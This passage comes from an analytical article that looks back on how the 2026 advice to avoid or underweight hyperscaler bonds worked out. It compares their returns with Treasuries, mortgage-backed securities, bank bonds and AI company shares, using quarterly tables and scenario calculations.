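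September was worse for almost all bondholders. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time since 2023, and the ten-year Treasury yield reached about 5.3%, according to Noguchi's *How Bond Funds Performed in Q3 2026* (2026). By then, a ten-year Treasury bought in mid-January had lost about 5%, even with interest included.

Noguchi gives returns on Morningstar's indices for the third quarter:

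| | Return, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Investment-grade bonds of all kinds | −3.4% |
| Treasuries of 5 to 10 years | −3.8% |
| Treasuries of 10 years or more | −8.0% |
| Junk bonds | −1.8% |

Junk bonds held up better than Treasuries because they usually have shorter durations and higher coupons. Interest rates hurt bond investors more in 2026 than defaults or AI did. The column warned about hyperscalers' bonds but not about long bonds in general, so a reader who swapped Meta's thirty-year bonds for thirty-year Treasuries would have avoided only part of the loss.

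Some of that loss has since reversed. Treasury yields fell from mid-October until 10 November, when a report of high inflation raised the ten-year yield by about 0.10 percentage points, according to Mortgage News Daily's *Is This The End of The Friendly Trend?* (2026).

### Mortgage securities and bank bonds

Ed Al-Hussainy's preferred alternative was mortgage-backed securities from Ginnie Mae, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These organisations guarantee that investors will be paid even if homeowners default. Ginnie Mae is part of the US government, which has also controlled Fannie and Freddie since 2008, so the risk that investors won't be paid is very low.

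But mortgage securities have limited upside too, as hyperscaler bonds do. Most American homeowners can repay early without a penalty. If interest rates fall, they refinance, and investors get their money back just when new bonds pay less. If rates rise, homeowners keep their cheap loans, and investors wait longer for money they could have lent at a higher rate.

Their return in 2025 was the best since 2010, according to Breckinridge Capital Advisors. They also started 2026 well, returning 1.67% in February, while the average spread on corporate bonds widened by 11 basis points and the S&P 500 fell 0.76% (Breckinridge Capital Advisors, 2026). Vanjani's suggestion would have done very well that month. The rise in interest rates later in the year must have hurt them, since they make up a large part of the investment-grade index that lost 3.4% in the third quarter.

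The mortgage securities weren't especially cheap either. Cambridge Associates' *Current Coupon MBS* (2026) recommended them in March partly because corporate spreads were close to record lows. But the spread on new mortgage securities was at the 39th percentile of the past 20 years, so it had been wider more often than not. It had narrowed partly because President Trump had directed Fannie and Freddie to buy $200 billion of the securities. The purchases benefited investors who already owned them but lowered the yield for later buyers.

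Professional investors disagree about mortgage securities. MetLife (2026), an insurer that also manages money for others, favoured American investment-grade debt in the third quarter and was underweight mortgage securities. It grouped them with investments that have low spreads and "asymmetric downside", a complaint similar to Vanjani's about hyperscaler bonds.

Bank bonds were the most popular corporate alternative, and they seem to have done well compared with hyperscaler bonds. In September, a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg described "spirited bidding" for the bonds of financial and industrial companies, but caution about those of AI companies. Banks make up 23% of the investment-grade market, and the market's average spread was slightly lower in November than a year earlier, so bank spreads can't have widened much unless other companies' spreads narrowed a good deal. If bank spreads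 stayed about level, a ten-year bank bond would have returned close to the −0.6% in the table above.

That supports Ryan Jungk's preference for banks, although choosing them still meant losing 0.6%, instead of 3.1%. Bank bonds also have some exposure to AI, because banks lend to data centre projects and trade with hyperscalers. An AI bust would hurt them too, though probably less than it would hurt Oracle.

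### Avoiding, underweighting and selecting

Vanjani's advice to avoid hyperscaler bonds altogether goes further than the four banks' advice to underweight technology debt, but the difference would have had little effect on an ordinary bond fund's returns.

The five hyperscalers make up 4.85% of Bloomberg's corporate bond index, up from 2.67% at the end of 2024, according to the Hedgeweek article. Suppose a fund had replaced all of that with ordinary corporate bonds that did 2.5 points better. Its total return would have improved by

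$$4.85\%\times2.5\approx0.12\text{ percentage points}$$

A fund that sold only half would have gained about 0.06 points. Holding slightly shorter bonds would have helped more. Treasury yields rose by 0.48 points from January to August, so a fund that cut its duration from 6.4 years to 5.4 would have saved about 0.48%.

Avoiding AI companies' bonds is a much bigger decision for investors who buy only very highly rated bonds. MetLife's investment arm estimates that AI-linked companies, including Nvidia, make up 34.6% of Bloomberg's index of double-A corporate bonds, up from 0.6% in 2020. A pension fund that wants only double-A corporate bonds would have to exclude more than a third of its market to avoid AI. Underweighting is more practical and would hurt the fund's results less if hyperscaler bonds recover.

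The Meta and Oracle bonds that Janet Rilling of Allspring picked as winners have done badly so far. In November, Meta's new notes due in 2033 paid 6.25%. If its ten-year bonds from January yielded about the same, they had lost roughly 9% of their price and paid about 4% in interest, for a return of −5%. Oracle's new notes paid between 7% and 8.65%. At those yields, a ten-year Oracle bond bought in January at a 5.78% yield had returned between −4% and −13%.

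These losses are only mark-to-market, but Meta's and Oracle's bonds were worse picks than Alphabet's because their spreads widened more. Investors could have chosen better, but in January the higher yields on Meta and Oracle probably made them look like the better value.

A selective lender can also look beyond the five hyperscalers. Stephen Snowden of Artemis preferred a software provider and a data centre company, which are probably Sage and Equinix because Portfolio Adviser tags his article with both names. Equinix would still give a lender some exposure to demand for data centres, without a hyperscaler's large borrowing plans.

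Investors can also choose between contracts. Brill reports that lenders increasingly want faster repayment, stronger leases, more collateral and completed buildings instead of construction projects. This is a sensible response to the weak covenants on Alphabet's and Meta's ordinary bonds, but borrowers don't have to accept these terms. In July, the data centre company QTS tripled a planned loan and cancelled a bond sale. Income Research + Management's *Weekly Fixed Income Market Update* (2026) gives this as an example of borrowers moving to whichever market suits them best.

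### Were the shares a better way to own AI?

In 2026, Meta's and Oracle's shareholders lost much more than owners of their ten-year bonds. Meta's shares lost about 15% by early November, compared with roughly 5% for its ten-year bond. Oracle's shares lost about a third, compared with a high estimate of 13% for its bond. Amazon's shares gained 12%, while its bonds almost certainly lost money.

Very long bonds gave investors less protection. Suppose an investor bought a thirty-year Meta bond at face value in January with a coupon of 5.75%. At a yield of 7% in November, it would be worth about $846 for each $1,000, a loss of around 11% after counting interest. At 7.5% the loss would be about 16%, roughly what Meta's shareholders lost. Vanjani had warned that bondholders could lose as much as shareholders without the same chance of a large gain.

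For most bonds, though, the falls were much smaller than for shares:

| | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia shares | 6 October to 30 November | −36.2% |
| Alphabet shares | October | −18.7% |
| Amazon shares | 3 August to 30 October | −15.4% |
| Meta shares | October | −15.2% |
| Microsoft shares | 4 to 30 November | −12.3% |
| Treasuries of 10 years or more | July to September | −8.0% |
| Typical long-term bond fund | July to September | −6.9% |
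| Investment-grade bonds of all kinds | July to September | −3.4% |

The investment-grade index's fall was its fourth-worst quarter in 25 years. The Nasdaq lost more than that by midday on 5 November.

Shares also moved more in ordinary months. From July to November, Amazon's monthly returns were +14.0%, −4.4%, −4.1%, −3.5% and +7.7%. Their standard deviation, roughly their typical distance from the average, is about 8.4 points. A bond with a duration of 7 would move that much only if its yield changed by 1.2 points in a month. The average hyperscaler yield rose by only 0.84 points from January to August. Five months of one company's returns can't measure volatility precisely, but the difference is too large for that to change the conclusion.

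Neither the shares' good year in 2025 nor their bad year in 2026 proves whether Vanjani was right to prefer them, because share returns vary so much that it could take decades to tell whether shareholders earn enough for the extra risk. The 2026 returns do show that an investor could be right about the bonds and still lose more money by buying the shares instead.

The advice works better if the investor replaces hyperscaler bonds mostly with Treasuries and buys only a few shares. The table compares $100 of hyperscaler bonds with a mix of $90 of Treasuries and $10 of hyperscaler shares over one year, using January's average yields and a duration of 7, with Treasury yields unchanged. In the bad case, the spread widens by 1.15 percentage points, which is how much UBS thought disappointing AI revenue could add to the average investment-grade spread. The other changes are illustrative.

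| | Change in share prices | Change in bond spread, in points | $100 of hyperscaler bonds | $90 of Treasuries and $10 of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does very well | +40% | −0.20 | +6.3% | +7.8% |
| Little changes | +5% | None | +4.9% | +4.3% |
| AI disappoints | −40% | +1.15 | −3.2% | −0.2% |

The mixture does better than the bonds in both extreme cases and slightly worse when little changes. In the bad case, the shares would have to fall by about 70% before the mixture lost as much as the bonds. Holding the mixture is the most convincing way to read Vanjani's advice, because the investor gets some of the upside while keeping most of the money somewhere safe.

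The mixture of Treasuries and shares would also have done better than the hyperscaler bonds in 2026. Treasuries returned about −1.1% from mid-January to August. Even if the shares had already lost the full 8% that they lost by November, the mixture would have lost about 1.8%, compared with 3.1% for the hyperscaler bonds. But the column said only to "stick to the stock market", not how much to put there. Someone who took that literally and moved the whole $100 into the five shares would have lost about $8.
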